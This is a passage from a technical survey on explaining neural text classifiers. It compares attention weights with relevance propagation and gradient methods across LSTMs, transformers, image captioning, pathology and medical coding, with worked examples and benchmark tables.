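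Convenience is a weak reason to use attention weights as explanations. Computing a gradient takes one line of code in common software and one backward pass. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes more programming, because each kind of layer needs its own rule, but it also needs only one backward pass for each class.

Their argument about what each method measures is convincing, but a method designed for a purpose can still serve it badly. Madsen and colleagues did not find gradient-based measures consistently more faithful than attention. They did not test LRP, and the toxic-comment experiment used LRP and attention to explain different models. The case for LRP over attention therefore depends mostly on how the two methods work and on LRP's results against methods other than attention.

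Bastings and Filippova limit their claim. They do not endorse any particular saliency method, and they think it is worth studying what attention does inside a model. They also accept that attention may be useful for other people and purposes, and cite an experiment in which attention trained on human markings helped people finish a task faster. They point out that a score for each word is an explanation only in a narrow sense. Such scores can't show how words depend on each other, so even if the scores for "not" and "good" are correct, people still have to work out that "not" reverses "good".

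### Rules chosen by hand

Developers who use LRP must choose a rule for each kind of layer, and that choice can matter more than whether they use LRP or another method. On the film reviews, the score for removing supporting words was 97 when the gate received no relevance and −3 when the gate and signal received equal shares. Both rules conserve relevance at the gates, so developers could not have used conservation to choose between them.

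The memory example suggests why proportional shares do so badly. The proportional rule divides the relevance of a product as if the gate and the signal had been added. The input gate was 0.5 and the candidate was −0.6, so their sum is −0.1. The rule would therefore split a relevance of −1.0 into 5.0 for the gate and −6.0 for the candidate. These shares add up to the correct total, but in magnitude they are five and six times the original relevance.

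This may also explain an unfavorable result that Poerner and colleagues mention. In a 2017 experiment by Ancona and colleagues, LRP did worse than gradient × input and occlusion on a sentiment LSTM. That experiment treated the gates differently, in a way that did not conserve relevance, so Arras and colleagues consider its results for recurrent networks inconclusive.

The αβ rule, an alternative rule for linear layers, handles positive and negative contributions separately. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) reports that in deep networks, the combined effect of many layers with this rule approaches a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix produces the same pattern of scores from any starting relevance, apart from the overall scale. The heatmap would look nearly the same for every class, which is also one of the main complaints about attention. The linear rule used in the LSTM studies does not have this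 problem.

*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) describes another difficulty in a small recurrent network whose prediction should depend mostly on the 80th input. The relevance scores exploded at earlier steps unless they were rescaled, in which case the 80th input had by far the highest score. This network was not an LSTM, but the example suggests that applying relevance rules to long sequences without checking the results is risky.

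*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) recommends that researchers justify the rule they choose for each layer. The tests above support the rule that gives an LSTM's gates no relevance, at least on short texts.

### Words that act through gates

A word can affect a prediction by opening or closing a gate, but the gate rule assigns it no relevance for that effect. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* illustrates this with a simple game in which a player moves left and right to collect coins and a moneybag, and only coins collected after the moneybag count. An LSTM without forget or output gates learned to predict the final reward from a record of the game.

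LRP with the usual gate rule gave relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag, although no coin would have counted without it. The network had stored that the player had the moneybag and used this information to open the input gate for later coins. When the researchers gave the gates a proportional or equal share of the relevance, LRP also gave some relevance to the moneybag. But these two rules had failed on the film reviews, so no gate rule was best for both networks.

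Something similar could happen in a text if "not" worked mainly by closing the gate for the next word. In the five-class sentiment classifier, "not" did get a high score in "not good", so at least part of its effect must have reached the output another way. The missing part is hard to detect because the scores can add up to about the right total even if some words score too low and others too high.

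*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* also proposes changing the network to make it easier to explain, for example by removing the forget gate and letting the current word affect the memory only through the candidate. Such a network may need more memory cells to solve the same problem. Its explanations also apply only to that network, so they can't help a moderator who wants to understand a standard LSTM already in use.

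### Fifty nearly identical heatmaps

LRP's results were much less clear on a harder task, summarizing news articles. Tuckey, Broda and Russo (2019), in *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization*, applied it to an LSTM model with attention. Each word of a summary is a separate prediction, so they produced a heatmap of the article for each of the first 50 words.

For any one article, the 50 heatmaps were almost identical, even for unrelated words such as "the" and "investigation". But the attention weights changed drastically from word to word and did not correlate with the LRP scores. The heatmaps also missed words that seemed important, such as "video" in an article whose summary was largely about a video.

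Tuckey and colleagues suggest that the model got most of its information about the article through a route other than attention, which would make attention weights misleading explanations. When they blocked the relevance passing through the attention layer, the heatmaps barely changed. This fits their suggestion but doesn't confirm it, since LRP could have underestimated how much the attention layer mattered. The model was also a poor summarizer that often repeated itself, so it may really have used much the same information for every word it generated.

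To check the heatmaps, the researchers averaged the absolute values of each word's scores across all 50 and deleted the 7% of an article's words with the highest averages. For one article, this turned the summary into endless repetition of the marker for unknown words, while deleting the bottom 7% did little harm. For another article, the two deletions made no clear difference. LRP had apparently found the important words in the first article but not in the second, though neither heatmap looked more convincing than the other.

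## Combining attention weights with relevance propagation in an LSTM

In a single sentence of their journal article, Risch and colleagues proposed a hybrid that uses LRP for the fully connected layer, which computes the class scores, and the attention weights below it. They did not build it or say how to join the two parts, and no published text classifier seems to use exactly this hybrid. When the last layer is linear, however, the hybrid scores each position by its contribution to the class score, α_i (w_c·h_i), and researchers had already tested very similar scores under another name.

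### From the class score to the hidden states

Multiplying each attention weight by the class score would be the simplest way to combine the two parts, but it would add no information to the attention weights. Every position would get a score with the same sign, and the heatmap would have the same pattern for every class. In the review "dull plot, superb acting", "dull" and "superb" would still be equally dark.

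LRP avoids this by treating each entry of the document vector separately. Let d_k be entry k of the document vector, h_ik entry k of hidden state i, and w_ck entry k of the class vector. With the stabilizer ε left out, the calculation has two steps:

1. Entry k adds d_k × w_ck to the class score, so LRP gives it that amount as its relevance. The bias keeps b_c.
2. Entry d_k is the sum of α_i h_ik over all positions. If the weights count as fixed numbers, position i gets the fraction α_i h_ik / d_k of the entry's relevance, which comes to α_i h_ik w_ck.

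Adding up a position's shares over all entries gives α_i (w_c·h_i). The scores of all positions add up to the class score minus b_c.

In "you are a fool", the two entries of the document vector have relevances of 2.34 and 0.31 for "toxic". The position of "fool" receives 2.28 from the first entry and 0.34 from the second, or 2.62 in total. The 0.34 is more than the second entry's full relevance because the other three words together receive −0.03 from that entry. Across both entries, those three words receive 0.03.

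This calculation suits the toxic-comment classifier because both α_i and w_c differ between labels such as "toxic" and "insult". It also takes little compute, since a comment of the maximum length, 250 words, needs only 250 dot products of 50-dimensional vectors and no backward pass through the LSTM.

The hybrid should also improve the misleading heatmaps of non-toxic comments. If a full stop has a weight of 0.8 and an evidence value of −3 for "toxic", its score is their product, −2.4, which marks it as a sign that the comment is harmless. If its hidden state carries no evidence either way, its score is zero and it appears pale in the heatmap.

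The hybrid would probably score much higher than plain attention on the explanatory power index. That would be weak evidence that it gives better explanations, because signed scores can leak the predicted class into the test.

### The same scores from a gradient

With a linear last layer, the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weight α_i is the class evidence, w_c·h_i. Multiplying this gradient by the weight also gives α_i (w_c·h_i), so in this case the hybrid is the same method as attention times gradient.

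If ε is zero, the equality also holds with extra layers of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It fails for tanh layers because LRP passes relevance through them unchanged, while the gradient shrinks wherever the tanh curve is flat. Liu and colleagues also found that, on Yelp and SST, nearly all the explanation methods they tested gave the top word a misleading sign more often as the number of nonlinear layers grew.

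The scores change if the gradient is that of a probability. Serrano and Smith used the probability of the predicted class, and the gradient of a probability p_c with respect to α_i is

p_c × (w_c·h_i − Σ_k p_k (w_k·h_i))

The sum runs over all classes, so the bracket compares the evidence for class c with the average evidence for all classes, weighted by their probabilities.

With three or more classes, this comparison can change both the ranking and the sign. Suppose a news classifier gives "sports" a probability of 0.6, "business" 0.4 and every other class almost nothing. One hidden state has evidence of 2 for "sports" and 3 for "business". The hybrid gives this position a positive score for "sports", although the position moves the prediction toward "business". The probability-weighted average evidence is 2.4, so the gradient of the "sports" probability is 0.6 × (2 − 2.4) = −0.24, and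 its negative sign is more informative. Developers could get the same sign from LRP by starting it from the "sports" score minus the "business" score.

A classifier with a single score per label, such as "toxic", has no such problem. The gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the evidence, where p is the probability of "toxic". Within a comment, this factor changes the size of the scores but not their signs or ranking. It is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%, so comments with probabilities closest to 0 or 1 would get the smallest scores. This is a reason to prefer the class score for comparing comments.

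For such a classifier, the hybrid therefore ranks hidden states exactly as the product of attention weight and gradient does, which Serrano and Smith published in 2019. That ranking succeeded in their erasure tests and in the violation tests of Liu and colleagues, which is good evidence that the hybrid would supply most of the missing signs.

### What the combination leaves out

The hybrid method scores the LSTM's hidden states rather than the words themselves. If the hidden state at a full stop carries the meaning of "awful", the method assigns that word's relevance to the full stop, although the score, unlike an attention weight, can be positive or negative.

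The hybrid score is also near zero at any position where the attention weight is near zero. Suppose a comment contains "idiot", with evidence of 4 for "toxic" and a weight of 0.99, and "stupid", with evidence of 3 and a weight of 0.01. Their hybrid scores are 3.96 and 0.03. If the writer deletes "idiot" and the other hidden state stays the same, "stupid" gets all the weight and the class score only falls from 3.99 to 3. A writer who relied on the hybrid scores would remove only "idiot", and the comment would be rejected again.

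Risch and colleagues' other complaint, that attention marks only a few words, therefore still mostly applies. The heatmap can even become sparser, because a word with a large weight but no evidence gets a score of zero. Occasionally it becomes less sparse, because strong evidence can offset a small weight. For example, a word with a weight of 0.8 and evidence of 0.5 gets the same score, 0.4, as a word with a weight of 0.1 and evidence of 4.

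Finally, the hybrid takes the weights as given and ignores how the attention layer chose them. Suppose a comment consists of "fool", with an evidence of 4, and "lol", with an evidence of zero, and each has a weight of 0.5. The class score is 2, and the hybrid assigns all of it to "fool". But without "lol", the score would be 4, so "lol" halved it by drawing weight away from "fool". In general, removing position i and rescaling the other weights lowers the class score by

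α_i × (e_i − average) / (1 − α_i)

Here e_i is the evidence at position i, and the average is the weighted average of the evidence in the text. The hybrid score, α_i × e_i, leaves out the average.

LRP can also account for how the model chose its attention weights, but this requires another rule. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes AttnLRP, a variant for transformers that divides relevance equally between the two factors of a product. The attention weights therefore get half the relevance, which LRP passes back through the softmax. This rule might not help here, because an equal split between gate and signal failed badly on the LSTM for film reviews.

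Another option is to explain the attention weights separately. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) starts LRP from the attention weights of a brain-scan classifier instead of from its class scores. With a text classifier, this could show which words caused a full stop to get a large weight, but not whether that weight raised or lowered the predicted class's score.

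### Continuing to the words

Entry k of hidden state i has a relevance of α_i h_ik w_ck, which the LRP rules for LSTMs can propagate back to the word vectors. These rules assign no relevance to the gates.

For example, a review might consist of "awful" followed by a full stop, with both hidden states having an evidence of 3 for "negative" and the full stop having 90% of the attention weight. The hybrid gives the full stop 2.7 and "awful" 0.3. If LRP then sends 80% of the full stop's relevance back to "awful", and the relevance at "awful" stays there, the full stop ends up with 0.54 and "awful" with 2.46. The total is still 3, ignoring what the LSTM's biases and the stabilizer absorb.

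Full LRP is better suited to a moderator's question, which is about words. It also meets Bastings and Filippova's main objection to attention, that it describes one step in the middle of the calculation. But full LRP depends on more rules, and the gate rule can miss words that act by opening or closing gates. The hybrid does not have this weakness at the level of hidden states, where its scores add up exactly to the class score. Comparing the two heatmaps could also be useful. If LRP moves a lot of relevance away from a position, the hidden state there probably carries information about other words.

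Tuckey and colleagues got nearly identical heatmaps for news summaries, which is a reason to be cautious about the full method. They passed relevance through attention in the same way, treating the weights like gates. In their summarizer, however, information about the article could also bypass attention. That can't happen in the text classifier, because everything that affects the class score goes through the document vector.

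### How much it helps an ordinary LSTM

*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, by Chrysostomou and Aletras, comes closest to testing the hybrid on LSTM text classifiers. They trained classifiers on film reviews (SST and IMDB), AG News, tweets about drug side effects and the anemia records. For each text, they ranked the words and deleted them in order, starting with the highest-ranked, until the predicted class changed. Unlike Serrano and Smith, they deleted the words themselves, so the results reflect any mixing in the LSTM.

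The table shows the average share of a text's words that had to be deleted, for bidirectional LSTMs and for networks that process each word without its context. Lower is better. For each kind of network, the values for the last three methods are averages of the paper's ten results, from five datasets and two attention formulas. Word omission ranks words by how much the probability falls when each is deleted alone.

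| Ranking | LSTM | Without context |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 56% | 41% |
| Weight × gradient | 44% | 17% |
| Word omission | 42% | 36% |
| Gradient × input | 41% | 22% |
| Integrated gradients | 33% | 22% |

In the model without context, multiplying the attention weight by the gradient gave the best ranking. In the LSTM, the product improved on plain attention but was clearly worse than integrated gradients, which follow the calculation back to the word vectors. This would be expected if the product corrects the signs but the LSTM still mixes information from different words in each hidden state. Deleting only the top-ranked word gave similar results for the LSTM, changing 6.2% of predictions when words were ranked by attention and 8.3% when they were ranked by the product.

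Results differed widely between the datasets behind these averages. With the LSTM, even integrated gradients needed at least 80% of the words on the tweets, compared with 7% on IMDB. The gaps between 41%, 42% and 44% are too small to mean much. None of the rankings came from LRP, so the table doesn't show how the hybrid compares with full LRP. Testing that would require applying both methods to the same attention LSTM and the same texts.

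### Adding a fixed score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras did not aim to test the hybrid. They wanted to make attention more faithful by changing the classifier, and the numbers above are their baseline. In their new design, called task-scaling or TaSc, the document vector becomes

Σ_i α_i s_i h_i

The extra number s_i depends only on the word at position i, so "superb" has the same s_i in every review. In the simplest version, each word in the vocabulary has one trained number, and the network multiplies the word's vector by this number and sums the entries to get s_i. A second version trains a separate number for each entry of the word vector, and a third passes the scaled vector through a small convolutional layer.

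In this design, the hybrid score for the new classifier is α_i s_i (w_c·h_i), the product of the attention weight and the gradient of the class score. The factor s_i can be negative, so it can reverse the direction of a position's evidence. The attention weight alone omits both s_i and the class evidence, which may be why it became a worse guide to the most important word. With the simplest version in an LSTM, deleting the word with the largest weight changed 4.8% of predictions, down from 6.2%, while deleting the word with the largest product changed 12.8%, up from 8.3%.

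The share of words they had to delete also fell, from 44% to 20% for the product. The gain was largest for long texts. On the anemia records, which average about 2,180 words, the number of deletions fell from roughly 220 to 44 across all the types of network they tested. Classification was hardly any worse. For LSTMs with additive attention, the F1 score rose from 0.75 to 0.79 on SST and fell by at most 0.02 on the other datasets.

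It is less clear that the explanations became more faithful. Word omission, gradient × input and integrated gradients also needed fewer deletions on most of the new classifiers, so part of the improvement may come from the classifiers themselves, which seem to change their predictions more easily when a few words are missing.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that their explanations beat these three methods in 40 of 50 comparisons. With an LSTM and additive attention, the product needed 4% of the words on IMDB, against 7% for integrated gradients, and 38% on AG News, against 30%. But like the toxic-comment experiment, this comparison changes the model and the explanation method together, because they applied the product to the new classifiers and the other methods to the ordinary ones. The new design also can't be used to explain a standard classifier that is already deployed.

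### Fixed attention weights in image captioning

*Explain and Improve* (Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) develops a full version of LRP with fixed attention weights for image-captioning models. One of these models uses LSTMs and additive attention. For each word of the caption, the attention layer assigns weights to regions of the photograph, and another weight sets how much the model relies on the text it has already generated. LRP starts from the score of the new word and propagates relevance back through the last layer, the LSTMs and the attention layer to the pixels and the earlier words. At the attention layer, it assigns all the relevance to the features and none to the weights, as in the hybrid.

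The signed scores held up reasonably well in several tests:

- Removing the three earlier words with the highest LRP scores lowered the probability of the new word more often, and by more on average, than removing words chosen by gradient methods or at random.
- Masking the 20 image patches with the highest LRP scores often stopped the model from naming the object.
- Positive scores fell inside the box around the named object much more than negative scores did.

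The image weights could not have produced the first result, because they don't measure the relevance of individual earlier words. This gives LRP an advantage when a prediction draws on several kinds of input. The advantage matters less in a text classifier, where every input is a word.

LRP was much less effective at detecting objects that the model had invented. Sun and colleagues compared 1,027 correctly named objects with 715 that were not in the photograph. They summarized each heatmap by a single number and measured how well it separated the two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best LRP number scored 0.602, and the best number from the attention heatmap scored 0.560. The attention layer's weight for the image as a whole, as opposed to the text, scored 0.601, so it did about as well as LRP without requiring a backward pass.

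They also used only the part of the hybrid above the attention layer, applying LRP to just the last layer after the model had chosen a word. They then scaled up the features that supported the word, scaled down those that opposed it, and trained the model further on the resulting predictions. This raised the precision of common object words in 13 of 16 comparisons with ordinary further training, with the largest gain from 60.7 to 65.0. Agreement with human captions changed little in most cases, though for one model CIDEr, a common measure of agreement, fell from 107.4 to 103.0. The gains suggest that the signs of the last layer's relevance scores carry usable information, at least about captions.

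### Slides cut into patches

Pathology models may be the closest structural match to an attention text classifier. They cut a very large microscope image into patches, turn each patch into a vector and combine the vectors into one prediction for the whole slide, often with an attention layer. *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) applied LRP to such models in three artificial settings and on four real datasets. This approach consistently did better than earlier explanation methods, with the clearest gains in faithfulness on difficult predictions of biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease or its likely course).

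Unlike words in an LSTM, patches are not mixed before the attention layer if the program computes each vector from one patch alone, so the score of a vector is also the score of its patch. The result is therefore encouraging for the step from class score to hidden states, but it provides little evidence about the step from hidden states to words. Even in pathology the evidence is limited. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues wrote in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (March 2026) that the validity of the field's heatmaps "has barely been investigated".

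## Attention weights and relevance methods in transformers

An LSTM classifier has one set of attention weights per text, or one per label, whereas a transformer has thousands per text. No single set determines the transformer's prediction. The smaller version of BERT, for example, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In every head, each token (a word or part of a word) has its own set of weights over all the tokens in the text. A comment of 20 tokens therefore has 144 × 20 = 2,880 sets of weights, each summing to one.

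An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's current vector. The attention score of token i for token j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by a constant. Softmax turns these scores into weights, and the head's output for token i is the weighted sum of the values. A small network called an MLP then processes each token separately. Skip connections add the token's previous vector to the output of each step, so the new vector keeps some information about the token. BERT places a special classification token at the start of each text and computes the class scores from that token's final vector.

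### Which weights to show

Averaging all the heads would give a single heatmap, but the heads do different things. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) showed this for translation models with 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. Some heads nearly always put their largest weight on the next or the previous word. Others linked verbs to their subjects or objects. One head in the first layer gave more weight to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, it picked out the rarest word in 66% of the sentences where that word was not among the 500 most common.

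Voita and colleagues used LRP to measure how much each head contributed to the score of the predicted word, and found that a few heads in each layer contributed far more than the others. Heads that concentrated their weight on one word were usually among them. The exception was the rare-word head, which contributed the most in its layer even though its weights were spread out.

They then continued training with a penalty that switched heads off. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15, so an average over all 48 would come mostly from heads the model could learn to do without. The original model may still have used those heads, because the encoder could adapt as they were removed.

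Each layer also mixes the tokens, so a weight in the last layer applies to a vector that may already contain information from the whole text. Attention rollout, a 2020 method, tries to trace this mixing by multiplying the averaged weights of successive layers. It also adds a link from each token to itself to account for skip connections, which the following example leaves out. In the last layer, the classification token puts 0.9 of its weight on a full stop and 0.1 on "awful". In the layer below, the full stop puts 0.8 on "awful" and 0.2 on itself, and "awful" puts all its weight on itself. Rollout then gives "awful" a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82.

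Rollout therefore corrects for some of the mixing that an LSTM heatmap ignores. But it uses only the attention weights, not the values or the MLPs, and gives the same result for every class.

### Attention sinks

In large language models, much of the attention falls on the first token, whatever that token is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named this an attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They found it while trying to reduce memory use on long texts. When Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

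Xiao and colleagues attribute the large attention weights on the first token to softmax, which makes each head's weights sum to one even when no token is relevant. In causal models like Llama, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token is a convenient place for the unneeded weight because it is the only one that every other token can attend to.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of the weight on average. In Llama-3 8B, 99% of the heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. The first token's value vector is unusually short, so the token adds little to the head's output, even though a heatmap of the weights would shade it darkest. For example, a weight of 0.8 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08,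 less than half as long as the one from a weight of 0.2 on a value vector of length 1.

To find out what attention sinks do, Gu and colleagues trained small models in which every head had an extra trained key with its value fixed at zero, so attention to this key adds nothing to the output. In the ordinary model, 18% of the heads had a sink on the first token. With the extra key, none did, but 73% had one on the extra key, and the models predicted text equally well. This is good evidence that sinks serve largely to absorb surplus attention weight.

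They also changed how the model computes the weights.

| Weights | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, rescaled to sum to one | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, no fixed total | 0.4% | 3.70 |

The fixed total therefore matters more than the exponential function in softmax. In a billion-parameter model, removing the fixed total reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2% but raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

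Sinks may be useful. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. A head that puts most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero adds little information from other tokens, so the tokens' representations stay more distinct. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes it as unclear whether sinks are a problem.

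A sink on the first token differs from the large weights that LSTM classifiers put on full stops, because an LSTM's hidden state at a full stop can summarize the text before it. In a causal transformer, the first token receives no information from other tokens, so its vector is the same whatever text follows. Sinks can also form on later full stops and line breaks, which do receive information from earlier tokens. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites recent work arguing that sinks carry global information that affects the output. Researchers should therefore check a sink's values before concluding that it is empty.

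### Removing the sinks

Xiao and colleagues proposed adding a trained token to the start of every training text to serve as a dedicated attention sink. The sink is then easy to leave out of a heatmap, but it still receives attention weight.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, removed most of the attention sink by multiplying each head's output by an LSTM-style gate, computed from the token that is attending. The gate can close when a head has nothing useful to output, so the head no longer needs a sink. The table shows results for models with 15 billion parameters.

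| Gate | Attention to the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| On the output, one number per entry | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| On the output, one number per head | 7.3% | 5.79 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| On the output, same for every input | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| On the output, limited to 0.5–1 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

Every gate in the table improved perplexity, but the sink nearly disappeared only when each head had its own gate that depended on the attending token and could close almost completely. Gating added less than 2% to computing time.

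Qiu and colleagues did not test whether the weights had become better explanations. The heatmaps would look more sensible without the sink, but they would omit the gate. A head could put 90% of its weight on "fool" while its gate was nearly shut, and "fool" would contribute almost nothing. The average gate value in the best model was only 0.116, so this omission could matter a great deal. In the final layer, the gate strengthened the heads' tendency to attend to single tokens, so the weights did not become evenly spread.

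### Adding the class to the attention maps

Neither many heads nor many layers make the weights depend on the class, because BERT still computes all of them before any class score. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, bring the class in afterwards:

1. Choose a class and pass its relevance back to the attention weights in every layer with a version of LRP.
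2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the same weights.
3. Multiply each weight's relevance by its gradient, replace negative products with zero, and average over the heads.
4. Combine the layers as in rollout, and read off the scores of the classification token for the other tokens.

Skip connections cause a numerical problem in the first step. If one input adds 1,001 to a unit and the other subtracts 1,000, a relevance of 1 is split into 1,001 and −1,000, which still sum to 1 but are individually very large. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the relevance that each input receives.

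The main tests used a transformer that classifies photographs. They masked pixels in order of relevance and averaged the model's accuracy over masking levels from 10% to 90%. If the relevance scores are accurate, accuracy should be low when the most relevant pixels are masked first and high when the least relevant are masked first.

| Method | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
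| Attention weights, last layer | 24.0 | 45.6 |
| Attention rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 41.9 | 43.5 |
| LRP, last attention layer | 19.6 | 50.5 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.0 | 54.2 |

When they explained the true class instead of the predicted one, their results improved to 16.0 and 55.0. The results of the two LRP versions in the table barely changed, which suggests that those versions' heatmaps hardly depended on the class. One version counts only positive contributions, much like the LRP rule that can make heatmaps for all classes look alike, so the finding does not apply to the rule used for LSTMs.

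Most of the gain came from multiplying relevance by gradients in the last layer. Using that layer alone gave a score of 18.0 when the most relevant pixels were removed first, only one point worse than combining all the layers.

The evidence for text is weaker. The method matched the words people had marked in film reviews better than the alternatives did, but this agreement measures only plausibility.

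Step 3 also removes every negative score. For "dull plot, superb acting", the method could produce different heatmaps for the "positive" and "negative" classes, but neither heatmap could mark a word as counting against its class. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) extends the approach by favoring relevance that passes through important heads.

### Passing relevance through the softmax

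To get signed scores for the input tokens, LRP has to cross the attention layers. A common version treats the attention weights as fixed numbers, as the hybrid for LSTMs does. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also account for how the model chose the weights. AttnLRP splits each product's relevance equally between the value and the attention weight, then passes the weight's half back to the attention score u_i:

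relevance of u_i = u_i × (R_i − α_i × Σ_j R_j)

Here R_i is the relevance that has reached the weight α_i.

In the comment made up of "fool" and "lol", each word has half the attention weight. LRP with fixed weights gives "fool" the entire class score of 2, although "lol" halved that score. AttnLRP splits this score equally between the value of "fool" and its weight, so each gets a relevance of 1. If both words have an attention score of 2, the softmax formula then gives 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 to the attention score of "fool" and 2 × (0 − 0.5) = −1 to that of "lol". The negative relevance is correct because "lol" drew weight away from "fool".

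The same formula can give different relevances even when the attention weights and the prediction are identical. If both attention scores were −2 instead of 2, the weights and the prediction would not change, but the relevances would be −1 for "fool" and 1 for "lol". This happens because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, whereas the formula treats a score of zero as neutral. Tests are therefore needed to show whether the method works well in practice.

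Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens from most to least relevant, then in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area is better, and random scores give about zero. They ran this test on Llama-2-7B with film reviews and with next-word prediction on Wikipedia. The last two columns show, for two other models, how often the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer to a question about a passage.

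| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia | Mixtral, answers | Flan-T5, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 5% | 2% |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% | 10% |
| Rollout with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% | 94% |
| LRP, fixed weights | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |

Rollout did worse than random scores on Llama. Attention sinks are a possible reason, since rollout accumulates the weight on the first token over many layers, but the experiment did not test this.

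AttnLRP was best or tied for best in every column. Rollout with gradients, a simpler successor to the method of Chefer and colleagues, came surprisingly close. It multiplies attention weights by their gradients and needs no LRP rules. It beat LRP with fixed weights on Wikipedia and in both question-answering tests. The product of attention and gradient, which equals the hybrid score in a simple LSTM classifier, is therefore still useful in transformers if a method traces it through the layers.

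For a transformer that classifies images, LRP's score depended much more on the rule for the ordinary linear layers than on the softmax formula. LRP with fixed weights scored 2.53 with the standard rule and 6.06 with one that reduces noise. Adding the softmax formula to the better version raised the score only to 6.19.

AttnLRP also assigns relevance to units inside the model, which researchers can then change. When a small language model completed "Ice bears live in the", one relevant unit was one that responded to texts about cold places. When Achtibat and colleagues switched it off and strengthened a unit associated with sweets, the model continued with a candy store instead of the Arctic. This is weak evidence about the relevance scores, because strengthening the sweets unit might have had the same effect whatever its relevance.

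### Different winners for different models

Later comparisons were less favorable to AttnLRP. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* repeats the verb-subject test on transformers, using about 29,000 ordinary sentences. The methods explain the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. The table shows how often one of the two tokens ranked highest by each method belonged to the subject.

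| Method | BERT | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 87% | 69% |
| LRP, fixed weights | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 88% |
| Size of the gradient | 78% | 59% | 28% |
| Gradient × input | 29% | 26% | 37% |
| Random | 8% | 28% | 24% |

ALTI-Logit, which also treats attention weights as fixed, traces relevance back through the attention layers but not through the MLPs. ALTI-Logit performed best on GPT-2, where AttnLRP did slightly worse than ordinary LRP, but AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama. The same methods were best on larger versions of GPT-2 and Llama, and the researchers could not explain the difference between the model families.

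In several Llama examples, ALTI-Logit also gave high relevance to the marker at the beginning of the text, where a sink normally forms. Class-specific scores may therefore have sinks too.

Errors in the benchmark can change the result. An earlier version treated the first subject in each sentence as the correct one, even when it belonged to another verb. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 for GPT-2 small on that version and 0.81 with the correct subjects, on a measure that equals 1 when the subject always ranks first.

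Newer work also uses AttnLRP to score parts of a model, such as attention heads and MLPs, instead of tokens. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), AttnLRP did slightly worse than integrated gradients at this task in all ten settings, for example 1.19 against 1.20 on addition. Integrated gradients did much worse than AttnLRP at scoring tokens in the 2024 tests, so a method's rank for tokens may not hold for model parts.

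Word order is also a problem for all of these methods. Many current models, including Llama, encode positions by rotating the queries and keys, so position affects the output only through the attention weights. LRP that treats these weights as constants therefore assigns no relevance to position. AttnLRP does pass relevance to the queries and keys, but a single score per token cannot separate the effect of a word from that of its position.

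### Attention and gradients in medical coding

The medical coding models have separate attention weights for each code, but those weights cannot show how the rest of the network used a word. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin et al., 2024) introduced AttInGrad, which combines attention weights with gradients. According to *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025), the method multiplies each entry of a token's input vector by its gradient, then multiplies the length of the resulting vector by the token's attention weight.

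Suppose a token has the input vector (0.2, −0.5), the gradient (3, 2) and an attention weight of 0.3. The products are 0.6 and −1.0, which form a vector of length 1.17, so the AttInGrad score is 0.35. Gradient × input would add the products and give −0.4, a negative value that indicates the token counts against the code. Taking the length discards the minus sign, so "No sign of pneumonia" could still get a high score for the pneumonia code, as it could with attention alone.

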